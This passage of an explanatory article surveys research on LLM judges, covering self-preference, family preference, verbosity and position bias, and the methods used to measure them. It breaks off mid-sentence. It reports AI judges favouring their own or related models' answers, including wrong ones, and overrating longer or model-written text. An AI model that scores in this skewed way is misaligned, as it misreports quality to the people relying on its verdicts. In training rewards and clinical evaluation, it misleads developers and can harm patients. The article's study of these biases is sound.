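# Self-preference and verbosity bias in LLM judges, and what shuffled question-response pairs reveal

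## How LLM judges score answers, and when a preference is a bias

A large language model (LLM) produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to grade answers, usually ones written by another model. It either scores a single answer or picks the better of two. Open-ended questions have no answer key, and people who can grade the answers well are slow and expensive. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of one verdict at about 5 cents from an LLM and about 75 cents from a person.

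Almost from the start, researchers have suspected that these judges favor their own text and long text. Neither preference is a bias by itself. A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good, and a long answer may score well because it covers more. A preference is a bias when it changes the score without a change in quality, so a study's findings depend heavily on how it measures quality.

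### What the judge reads

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole procedure as one line:

$$E \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here x is the material being judged, C is the prompt around it, ⊕ joins the two, and E is the evaluation the model generates, which can be a number, a choice, a label or a sentence.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the source of prompt templates that several later studies borrowed. Under its template for comparing two answers, the model acts as an impartial judge and considers helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. These instructions come first, followed by the question and then the answers, labelled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The judge writes a short explanation and ends with a letter for A, B or a tie. The template doesn't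 name the models that wrote the answers, so if a judge favours its own work under this prompt, it must be responding to something in the text itself.

The same template includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." The template for scoring a single answer from 1 to 10 has no such line. But both templates count level of detail as a merit, so a judge that gives a fuller answer a higher score is partly following instructions.

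Some prompts add a reference answer, a correct or model solution for the judge to check against. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, ten mathematics questions with the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked directly, but the wrong answers it was judging misled it.

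Other prompts add a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks one by one as met or unmet. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe the medical chat benchmark HealthBench, which has 5,000 test cases and 48,562 distinct criteria. Some criteria are negative, and an answer loses points for meeting them. Each criterion has a weight in the final score, but the judge does not see the weights.

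### One answer at a time, or two

In pointwise scoring, the judge gives a single answer a numerical score. In pairwise comparison, it is given two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The choice of method depends partly on how many judge calls are practical. Pointwise scoring needs one call per answer, while comparing every pair of answers means judging 45 pairs per question for ten models and 1,225 for fifty. Zheng and colleagues warned that pointwise scores may not reflect small differences between answers and may change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

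Pairwise comparison is prone to position bias, a tendency to pick whichever answer comes first (or, less often, second). When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept the same verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, 24%. Newer models have replaced both, but studies still run each comparison in both orders. The strict rule is to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. A finer method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A and B just before it writes its verdict. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) computes the score of answer A as p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) and averages it over the two orders. The resulting score, between 0 and 1, can show a preference too weak to change the verdict.

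A pointwise judge can score every answer too high, so a study has to separate that general leniency from favouritism toward particular answers. Pairwise judging avoids this problem because a win for one answer is a loss for the other.

### Where judges do the marking

Leaderboards are the most visible use of LLM judges. In GDPval-AA v2.1, AI agents complete 220 knowledge-work tasks and hand in finished files. Under Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares these submissions in pairs. The wins and losses become Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600 as the anchor.

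A judge's bias would probably do most harm in model training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards whatever the reward favours. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a simple reward in which an LLM judge passes or fails an answer on each criterion in a rubric. All criteria count equally, and the reward is the share passed, so an answer that meets six criteria out of eight gets 0.75. *Rubricon* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind that trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 500. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored the answers in both training and the final test. The test used rubrics written by experts, which is a real safeguard, but a quirk in how Gemini scores answers could still raise both the reward and the test result.

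HealthBench belongs to a third area, clinical evaluation, where expert time is especially scarce and an overrated answer may reach a patient. As the use of LLM judges has grown, so have doubts about it. *Neither Valid Nor Reliable?*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, argues that adoption has outpaced scrutiny and questions, among other things, the assumption that an LLM can stand in for human judgment. In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing judges. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that the company listed known faults, including that judges reward longer answers and tend to overrate their own outputs and those of related models.

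### Self-preference bias

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave early definitions of "verbosity bias" and "self-enhancement bias", a term they took from social psychology. Most later work calls the second one self-preference. They had six chat models answer the 80 questions of their MT-Bench test and compared each model's win rate under LLM judges with its win rate under human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because they had little data and the differences were small, they wrote that their study "cannot determine" whether the bias exists. They also noted that a controlled experiment would be hard, because it isn't easy to rewrite one model's answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

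What they lacked was a way to subtract quality. Write S for the judge's average score and Q for the average true quality on the same scale. Self-preference bias is then

$$B_{self} = (S_{own} - S_{others}) - (Q_{own} - Q_{others})$$

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a judge's score for an answer as the sum of the answer's true quality and the judge's bias towards it. The gap between two scores is therefore the gap in quality plus the gap in bias, and subtracting the quality gap leaves the bias gap. Since nobody observes true quality directly, a study needs a gold judgment, which is an independent verdict given by humans or other judges, or based on a known correct answer.

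In a hypothetical example that shows the size of the correction, a judge scores many answers out of ten, some its own and some by other models. Human experts score the same answers.

| Invented figures | Judge | Experts | Judge minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own answers | 8.4 | 7.9 | 0.5 |
| Other models' answers | 7.6 | 7.5 | 0.1 |
| Gap | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The judge scores its own answers 0.8 points higher than the others. The experts also score them higher, but by 0.4 points, so quality explains only half of the gap. The right-hand column gives the same unexplained 0.4 points, because the judge scores its own answers 0.5 points higher than the experts do and other answers 0.1 points higher. A study that looked only at the judge's own answers would report a bias of 0.5 points, which would wrongly count some general leniency as favouritism.

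Raw gaps can also hide a bias. Suppose the judge gives 7.6 to both groups, while the experts give its own answers 7.1 and the others 7.5. The judge looks even-handed, but the formula again yields 0.4. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with simulated scores in *Play Favorites*. They hold the bias fixed and vary the quality of the judge's own answers, and the visible gap shrinks or grows with that quality.

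There is a catch in the subtraction, which is that it treats one point from the judge as worth one point from the experts. Judges may stretch or squeeze the scale. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore fit a regression, which in simplified form reads

$$S = \text{constant} + \beta Q + \gamma\,[\text{own}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}] + \text{error}$$

The bracketed terms equal 1 when the label applies and 0 otherwise. The slope β measures how much the judge's score changes when the reference score changes by one point. At equal quality, γ is the extra credit the judge gives its own answers, and λ is the extra credit it gives answers by its relatives, called family preference. In one of their illustrations, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer of quality 0.5 then receives 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

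If β is 2, this judge spreads its marks twice as widely as the experts do, and a quality gap of 0.4 would produce a score gap of 0.8 without any favouritism. The four averages in the table cannot rule this out. Checking it requires the scores of individual answers, which show how the judge's marks rise with the experts' marks among answers by the same author.

A slope near zero causes an error in the other direction. If a pairwise judge chooses by coin toss and a rival model's answers are better than its own 80% of the time, it picks its own answer in 50% of cases when 20% would be right. Subtracting one from the other gives a self-preference of 30 percentage points, even though the judge has no preferences. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) defines self-preference in a way that avoids this problem. On questions where the judge's own answer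 was inferior, it measures how much more often the judge votes for that answer than for a similarly inferior answer from a different model, so the coin-tossing judge scores zero. This definition is stricter than the formula above, and there seems to be no good reason not to use it when the data allow, because the questions a model gets wrong are often the ones it is least able to mark.

Studies report the bias in different units, so their figures can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues subtract the win rate under gold judges from the win rate the judge gives itself, which would yield 30 points for the coin-tosser. Wataoka and colleagues take how often the judge agreed with humans who preferred its own answer, and subtract how often it agreed with humans who preferred the other answer. The coin-tosser would score zero. Pombal and colleagues take how often a judge passes its own answers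 on criteria they failed, and divide it by the same rate for unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that wrongly passes 3% of its own failures and 1% of other models' has a ratio of 3, although the difference is only two percentage points. They exclude related models because a judge that also overrated those would otherwise seem less partial to itself than it is.

### Verbosity bias and content-independent scoring

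For length the cleanest definition is an experimental one. Take an answer a to a question q, and make a longer version a<sup>+</sup> that adds words and no useful content. Verbosity bias is the average change in score:

$$B_{length} = E\,[\,S(q,a^{+}) - S(q,a)\,]$$

Long answers often contain more, so a correlation between length and score is not enough to show bias. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a general test in which an LLM edits an answer in a way that should not change its correctness or meaning, the judge marks both versions, and a changed verdict counts as bias. Whether the test is fair depends on the edit. A higher score is justified if the added sentences clarify something. If they obscure the point, a good judge should lower the score, so even an unchanged score favours length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) checks this with two sets of answer pairs.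 In the first set, the longer answer elaborates without adding facts, and in the second, it is more complete. A judge that attends to quality should choose the longer answer in the second set and have no reason to prefer it in the first.

Saito and colleagues instead use human preference as the standard. They test whether a judge agrees with people as often when people chose the shorter answer as when they chose the longer. People in their data also tended to favour longer answers, so a judge that copied this taste exactly would pass their test but might well fail the padding test. The right standard depends on the job. Human taste is the target when predicting what users will like, but it doesn't justify favouring longer answers when marking medical ones.

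Content-independent scoring is a more basic failure. A judge scores independently of content, in this sense, if an answer can expect the same mark under its own question as under somebody else's:

$$E\,[\,S(q_i,a_i)\,] = E\,[\,S(q_j,a_i)\,], \quad j \neq i$$

The test is to shuffle the questions and answers and score the mismatched pairs. Each answer keeps its length, style and author, and only its fit to the question changes. Most real judges will score the mismatched pairs somewhere between the original score and the lowest possible one. In an experiment from *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), an LLM-based system scored written answers to questions about competencies such as collaboration, with 1.0 as the lowest possible score. The answers averaged 3.11 under their own questions and 1.69 under questions about a different competency, so relevance clearly affected this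 system's scores. Under a different question about the same competency, they averaged 2.38. That smaller drop may be partly justified, because an answer about one team conflict can partly answer a question about another. A shuffle is therefore most informative when the questions are very different.

Under these definitions, a judge's scores alone cannot establish a bias. Testing for self-preference requires an independent measure of quality, because the answers a judge wrote may also be better. The other two definitions require changing one property of the input while holding the rest constant. To measure quality, researchers have had human experts score the same answers, used questions with known correct answers, or collected verdicts from independent judges. They have also edited an answer's length or the clues to its authorship, altered a judge's hidden states (the numbers it computes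 internally while reading), and shuffled questions and answers.

*The Unreliable Judges*, a medRxiv preprint from June 2026, combined several of these designs, with 71 human experts and six LLMs as evaluators. The researchers found strong self-preference among the LLM judges and traced much of it to verbosity by steering hidden states. They also found that long answers kept high scores even when paired with the wrong question.

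## Comparisons with human expert raters

Subject experts can provide an independent measure of quality. Researchers collect questions, gather answers from people and from models, hide who wrote each answer, and have experts and LLM judges score them all on the same scale. If the judges put the models' answers further ahead of the human answers than the experts do, either the judges overrate the models' answers or the experts underrate them, and the comparison alone can't show which.

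In *The Unreliable Judges*, 71 experts and six LLMs scored free-text responses, and neither group could reliably tell whether a person or an AI had written them. The LLMs' strong self-preference therefore probably didn't depend on correctly guessing the author, although style can affect a score even when the judge can't identify its source. Only the LLMs' scores correlated with length and lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is).

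This result has at least two possible explanations. Each LLM may favour its own text, or all six may favour the same features of AI writing, including length. Telling these apart requires answers from several models, judges from several model families, and a way to control for answer quality.

### A regression with human scores

Spiliopoulou and colleagues built the most careful version of that allowance. Their full equation adds two terms to the simplified one given earlier:

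$$\tilde S_{idmj} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S_{idm} + \gamma_j\,[m=j] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,[\text{same family},\ m\neq j] + \eta_d + \epsilon_{idmj}$$

The left side is the score that judge j gives to model m's answer to prompt i on quality dimension d, and S is the human score for the same answer. The new terms are δ, which accounts for each judge's overall leniency, and η, which accounts for any constant shift on a dimension such as conciseness. As before, γ stands for self-preference and λ for family preference. The researchers fitted the equation by ordinary least squares and counted a bias as significant if its 90% confidence interval excluded zero.

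The data came from 596 prompts, a mix of open questions and summarization tasks. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral lines, all since replaced, wrote 5,364 answers and then judged them. Three human annotators scored each answer on six dimensions, and the mean of their scores served as S. The annotators were in-house staff trained in the guidelines, so they were less specialized than the physicians in the clinical studies.

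The two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mostly for faithfulness to the source text. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small in absolute terms, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was only about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-preference, so the bias could swap their places in a ranking.

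These estimates assume that judge scores rise linearly with human scores, though a version with flexible curves gave much the same results. They also assume that the judge and the humans have the same preferences apart from self-preference. If a judge scores long answers higher than people do, and also writes long answers, γ will include that length bias. Adding answer length to the regression barely changed the estimates, but tone or formatting could cause the same problem.

 

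Error in the human scores can make an unbiased judge appear biased. Suppose a judge tracks true quality perfectly and doesn't favour its own answers, which are 0.4 points better than the rest. If rater error makes up half of the variation in the human scores for each model's answers, the regression slope will be about 0.5 instead of 1. The regression then attributes only 0.2 of the 0.4 points to quality and the other 0.2 to self-preference. For the same reason, an unbiased judge whose answers are worse than average would appear to be biased against them.

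The results partly fit this pattern, with two strong models biased upwards and a weak one biased downwards. The annotators' agreement was also low as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which averaged 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. However, alpha tends to be low when nearly every score is high, and all three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured itself despite being a weaker model. The bias of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed significant after the researchers dropped the answers of the two weakest models, and replacing the human scores with scores from an unrelated model family gave similar results. So the self-preference of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

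### Their own answers, or any model's answers

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, used a different correction. Their benchmark, MedQADE, has 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from German medical flashcards, each with answers from five models. Ten physicians marked answers as correct or incorrect, and nine LLMs did the same in February and March 2026. For each answer that a judge had written itself, the researchers took the judge's mark and subtracted the average mark from judges outside its family:

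$$\Delta_{self}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,S(A,r_i) - \bar S_{peer}(r_i)\,\right]$$

Four of the five models were ahead by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B was behind by 4.4. Five of six comparisons within a family were also positive, at 4.0 to 11.5 points.

Both scores in the formula are for the same answer, so differences in quality cancel, but a judge's general leniency doesn't. Removing that leniency would require subtracting the same difference calculated on answers by unrelated models. The formula also doesn't use the physicians' verdicts, so it measures how far the judge's scores depart from those of other LLMs.

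If part of the effect is self-preference, style is an unlikely cause, because the prompt told the models to supply only the missing word or short term. Shared mistakes are a more likely cause, since a model that picks a wrong term when answering may well accept the same term when marking, even with the flashcard's answer in the prompt as guidance.

*Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows the need for judges unrelated to the models they score. Seven models answered 25 questions about a group of rare lymphatic diseases, and three specialists scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote them. GPT-4's answers then served as references, leaving 150 answers from six smaller models for the LLM judges to score. Google's Gemma 3 gave the older Gemma 2 an average of 3.80, compared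 with 2.95 from the specialists. The researchers attributed this to general score inflation, since Gemma 3 overrated every model.

In the published averages, Gemma 3 rated Gemma 2's answers 0.85 points higher than the physicians did, and the other five models' answers 0.57 points higher on average. The difference of about 0.3 points is weak evidence of family preference, because Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, which have no tie to Gemma, also overrated Gemma 2's answers by about 0.3 points more than the rest. Either something about those answers led LLM judges in general to score them higher, or the physicians marked them down for faults that the judges missed.

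The same thing happened with human-written text in Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*. They took 157 messages from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic, an American medical centre, and compared the clinical team's replies with replies from a bot built on GPT-4. Three clinicians scored the replies without knowing the source. They rated the team higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot higher only for empathy. LLM judges scored the same replies on the same four criteria, for a total out of 20:

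| Judge | GPT-4 bot | Clinical team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.70 | 15.83 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.05 | 13.14 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.50 | 13.57 | 1.93 |

Hao and colleagues suggest that self-recognition contributed, but these figures are evidence against it. GPT-4o is closely related to the bot, yet it has the smallest gap of the three judges. Since the judges from Google and Meta prefer the bot at least as much, family preference isn't needed to explain the gap. Length can't explain it either, since the bot's replies averaged 135 words and the team's 132. GPT-4 itself would be the most informative judge, but the paper reports its preference inconsistently. According to the text, GPT-4 preferred the bot, but a figure caption lists 17.7 for the bot and 19.45 for the team.

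Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, found a similar tendency in German hospital documents. They tested six open-weight judges, which a hospital can download and run itself. In one part of the audit, four clinicians compared 35 human-written discharge summaries with versions by a Qwen3 model on five criteria. The clinicians favoured the human version in 84.6% of decisions and the Qwen3 version in 7.4%, and declared ties in the rest. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with example judgments in its prompt, chose the Qwen3 version in 33.7% and never declared a tie. Replacing the clinicians with it changed the winner in 41.7% of decisions. The 95% confidence interval is wide (27% to 58%) because there were only 35 pairs, and up to 8 points of the 41.7% may come from decisions where the clinicians declared a tie and the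 judge picked a winner.

gpt-oss-120b had not written any of these summaries, so its verdicts can't be self-preference. They could still be partly indifference, since tossing a coin on some of the pairs would also move the model's share from 7.4% towards 50%. The Mayo Clinic results are stronger evidence of a real liking for model text, because a judge that couldn't tell the replies apart would have scored them about equally.

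Pakull and colleagues also argue that self-recognition was not the main cause, because other judges switched their votes to the model's version more often than the Qwen3 model that wrote it. But they counted switches that happened when the two summaries changed places, and position bias alone can produce a switch to the model's version when the human version moves from first place to second. The judge Magistral Small switched to the model's version in 24% of cases and to the human one in 5%, a net 19 points. Its accuracy fell by the same 19 points, from 52% to 33%, when the human version moved to second place. The count therefore seems to measure position bias, and it remains open whether Qwen3 favoured its own summaries more than other judges favoured them.

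More recent LLM judges also have similar preferences. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a 2026 conference abstract, compared two kinds of model-written analysis of document collections. One came from a single prompt and the other from a series of structured prompts that, for example, drew out hidden assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and the open-weight GLM-5 all scored the structured version higher, by 7.6% to 32.0%. Of four experts who didn't know which version was which, two preferred the single-prompt version, one preferred the structured version, and one saw no real difference. The two who preferred the single-prompt version thought the "hidden" assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. Four people are too few to establish what experts prefer, but self-preference is unlikely to explain the models' scores, because judges from three model families all favored the same version.

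A panel of LLM judges from several developers can dilute each model's preference for its own text. But it won't reduce a bias that all the judges share, and their agreement may make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

### What the experts themselves prefer

Clinicians may favor answers written by other clinicians. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, using questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Five LLMs and a group of local clinicians answered the questions. Six other Rwandan clinicians and five LLM judges then rated a sample of 524 question-answer pairs from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria.

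The table below shows odds ratios. In the first column, a figure above 1 means that an LLM tended to give higher ratings to its own model family, or that a clinician tended to give higher ratings to humans. The second column gives the change in the odds of a higher rating for each unit of standardized length.

| Rater | Own kind | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.65 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.66 | 3.38 |
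| GPT-5 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.05 | 1.98 |
| MedGemma | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | no Claude answers | 2.57 |

Williams and colleagues conclude that the humans were the most biased towards their own kind, but the figures support a narrower claim. "Own kind" covers all human answers for a clinician but only one product line for Gemini, so an LLM judge that favoured all model text equally would get a ratio near 1 and look impartial. The clinicians may also have been right to prefer their colleagues' answers, which could have been better suited to Rwandan practice. No third party assessed whether they were. The researchers acknowledge that an LLM may disagree with clinicians because it is closer to the correct answer.

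Still, the possibility changes how to read any comparison of human and model text. Let E stand for the experts' average scores. The usual subtraction then gives

$$(S_{model}-S_{human}) - (E_{model}-E_{human}) = b_{judge} + b_{expert}$$

where the first b is the undeserved credit that the judge gives to model text, and the second is the undeserved credit that the experts give to human text. If experts overrate human answers by 0.3 points, a perfectly fair judge appears to overrate model answers by 0.3. The second term disappears when models wrote all the answers, because the experts then have no kin among the authors. The self-preference that Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured is therefore safe from this objection, and the Mayo Clinic and German results are not.

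Experts may need to recognise human text in order to favour it. In *The Unreliable Judges*, they could not reliably recognise it. In the German audit, one of the five criteria was "human-written", and the clinicians agreed on it more closely than on any other (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They could probably tell which summaries were human-written, and this may have influenced their ratings on the other criteria.

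Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can match them. In MedQADE, pairs of physicians reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A fair benchmark for a judge is how well each physician agrees with the majority of the other nine. That agreement was 0.71, and the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 against the whole panel. *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* (2026) made the same kind of comparison on 80 summaries. A panel of three LLM judges correlated with the experts' scores at 0.87, while individual experts correlated with the rest of their group at 0.82.

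A judge can rank most answers as physicians do and still be biased, for example by scoring its own answers slightly too high. In the summarization study, the LLM panel's scores on one dimension correlated almost as well with the experts' scores on a different dimension (0.85) as with their scores on the same one, so the panel was mostly measuring a single overall impression.

Agreement among LLM judges does not show that they are right. In the Rwandan study, pairs of LLMs agreed with each other (average kappa 0.53) more than pairs of clinicians did (0.32), and LLMs agreed with clinicians least (0.22). On one criterion, potential for demographic bias, nearly all the LLM judges gave every answer full marks, while the local clinicians saw differences.

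Some expert disagreement comes from vague instructions and can be reduced. The Mayo Clinic team started with two clinicians and loosely defined criteria. The clinicians' agreement on correctness was 0.50 in the first round and 0.69 in the second, after they wrote a rubric together. The rare-disease specialists, who scored accuracy alone, reached 0.85. Expert ratings seem to provide a much more consistent standard when experts answer one well-defined question than when they give a general verdict.

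### Length in the two sets of scores

The studies differ on whether experts' scores vary with answer length. In *The Unreliable Judges*, only the LLMs' scores correlated with length. In the Rwandan study, the clinicians and GPT-5 slightly favoured longer answers, to the same degree, while Claude, Gemini and GPT-OSS favoured them much more. The LLM judges' prompt included an explicit instruction not to let length affect their ratings.

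Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that LLM judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association nearly disappeared when the regression included human scores. In their data, the judges' preference for longer answers was therefore mostly shared by people or justified by better content. Zhao and colleagues found little correlation between length and score. For the LLM judges, it ranged from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 0.16 for a small DeepSeek model, and for the physicians it was 0.17.

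The task probably explains part of the difference. The rare-disease judges scored only accuracy and had a reference answer, which left little room to reward extra material. The Rwandan judges had no reference answer and rated 11 criteria, including whether the answer omitted anything important. A longer answer may deserve a higher score on that criterion. But length shouldn't help on the criterion about irrelevant content, and every LLM judge except GPT-5 was too lenient on it. All of these results are associations between length and score. To test causation, *The Unreliable Judges* steered the judges' hidden states in a separate experiment.

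### Noise between repeated runs

A judge's disagreement with experts also has to be larger than its disagreement with itself to be meaningful. LLMs usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different scores. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each with identical settings. On MT-Bench conversations, the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Llama 3.1 70B's alpha across its own runs was 0.27, closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

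Other judges were much more consistent. Repeated runs in the Rwandan study agreed with a kappa of 0.90. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o score each answer 50 times, and the average variance was 0.048, or a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. Scores for a single answer could still vary widely. Physicians gave full marks to one answer about whether a disease is hereditary, but GPT-4o gave it a 5 in 52% of runs, a 3 in 14% and a 1 in 34%.

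Random error shrinks as the number of answers grows. If the errors are independent, then comparing one model's 25 answers with 125 others leaves a noise of

$$\sqrt{0.048/25 + 0.048/125} \approx 0.05 \text{ points.}$$

That is small compared with the 0.3 points by which several judges overrated Gemma 2, but not compared with the self-preference that Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured, which was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.08 on a scale from 1 to 5. Detecting an effect of that size takes hundreds of answers or many repeated runs, though repeated runs don't show how the judge would treat other questions.

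How a model is run also affects how much its scores vary. *The Unreliable Judges* found more variation when researchers use a model through an API (a connection to the provider's servers) or process requests in batches. The rare-disease study's results are consistent with this. With the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero, four open models on the university's own computers gave identical scores in all 50 runs, while scores from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which ran on a cloud service at the same setting, varied.

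Making a judge's scores repeatable does not necessarily make them more accurate. When Haldar and Hockenmaier turned off random sampling (temperature zero) in a test of whether summaries matched their source articles, Qwen3's accuracy was 79.2%, about the same as the 79.4% of a typical single run with sampling. Taking the majority verdict of three random runs raised it to 80.6%, and the other two models gained between two and three points over a single run. Running a judge at temperature zero produces only one of its possible verdicts and doesn't show how much they vary.

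## Comparisons with correct answers and independent verdicts

Some tasks have answers that can be checked, such as mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming problems with tests. On these tasks, a judge's preference for its own answer is justified if that answer is correct and the rival's is wrong, and unjustified if the reverse is true. When both answers are right or both are wrong, correctness is no reason to prefer either, so researchers usually leave those questions out.

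*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 lines, which newer models have since replaced. The tasks were MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge) and MBPP+ (short programming exercises). Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, which ranged from a very small Llama model to GPT-4o. Every pair was presented in both orders.

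Models that were better at a task were also better at judging answers to it. The correlation between task accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. Better models also chose their own answers more often, and most of those choices were correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a MATH500 problem that only one of the two models had solved, it was right 96.57% of the time.

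Qwen2.5-72B was a much worse judge on the problems it had got wrong. When the rival had the correct answer, it picked its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, compared with 55% and 52% across all questions. On both tasks, stronger models tended to choose their own wrong answers more often than weaker ones.

The two findings are compatible because they are conditional probabilities that run in opposite directions:

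$$\text{justified share} = P(\text{own answer correct} \mid \text{judge picks own})$$

$$\text{unjustified rate} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{own answer wrong, rival's correct})$$

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 math problems, and exactly one of the two models is right on each. The judge's own answer is right on 95 problems. It votes for itself on 93 of those and on 4 of the 5 it got wrong. Then 93 of its 97 votes for itself, or 96%, are justified, yet it chose its own answer 80% of the time when that answer was wrong. A judge that always voted for itself would have a justified share of 95%. A high justified share therefore reflects the model's mathematical ability more than its fairness, and the unjustified rate, here 80%, is more useful.

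### Gold judgments from other models

For open-ended questions, Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, replaced the answer key with a majority vote of three LLMs: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judges give them. In theory,

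$$\text{DBG} = E\,[\,\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\,]$$

where δ is the quality gap between the judge's answer and the rival's, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap into a probability of winning. A score above zero indicates self-preference.

The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the same bias produces different scores in different match-ups. With b at 0.5, the DBG score is 12 percentage points when the two answers are equally good, but only about 2 points when δ is 3 and the judge's own answer would win 95% of the time even without the bias. A low score can therefore come from a lopsided match-up as well as from a fair judge.

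The main experiments used 500 prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions. Larger models had lower scores. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not consistently fairer. Of three models built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the ordinary chat version scored 2.6, and the two reasoning versions scored 4.8 and 0.6.

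When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in a single "attractive" style, the score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2. A humorous rewrite lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 8.4 to 5.9. Something in the original wording therefore seems to account for part of the preference, though not all of it.

Training data also affected the scores. The researchers trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same set of conversations. The resulting models scored 2.1 and 1.1, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the chat versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained separately. Shared training may have made the two models' answers more alike, which would give each judge less basis for preferring its own.

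The finding on size is the least certain of these, because a judge that chooses at random looks biased when its own answers are poor. If its answers deserved to win 8% of the time, it would still pick them 50% of the time, giving it a DBG score of 42.

### Bias or inability

Roytburg and colleagues built their 2026 study around this objection. As a baseline, they use the judge's votes for other models' losing answers, and the test has four steps:

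1. Find the questions on which the judge's answer lost to a reference model's answer, according to an answer key or gold judges.
2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own losing answer, averaged over both orders.
3. Find other models whose answers to the same question also lost to the reference answer. Replace the judge's answer with each of these and record the probability that the judge votes for it.
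4. Subtract the second probability from the first, average over all questions, and use a paired t-test to check whether the result is above zero.

For one question, the result is

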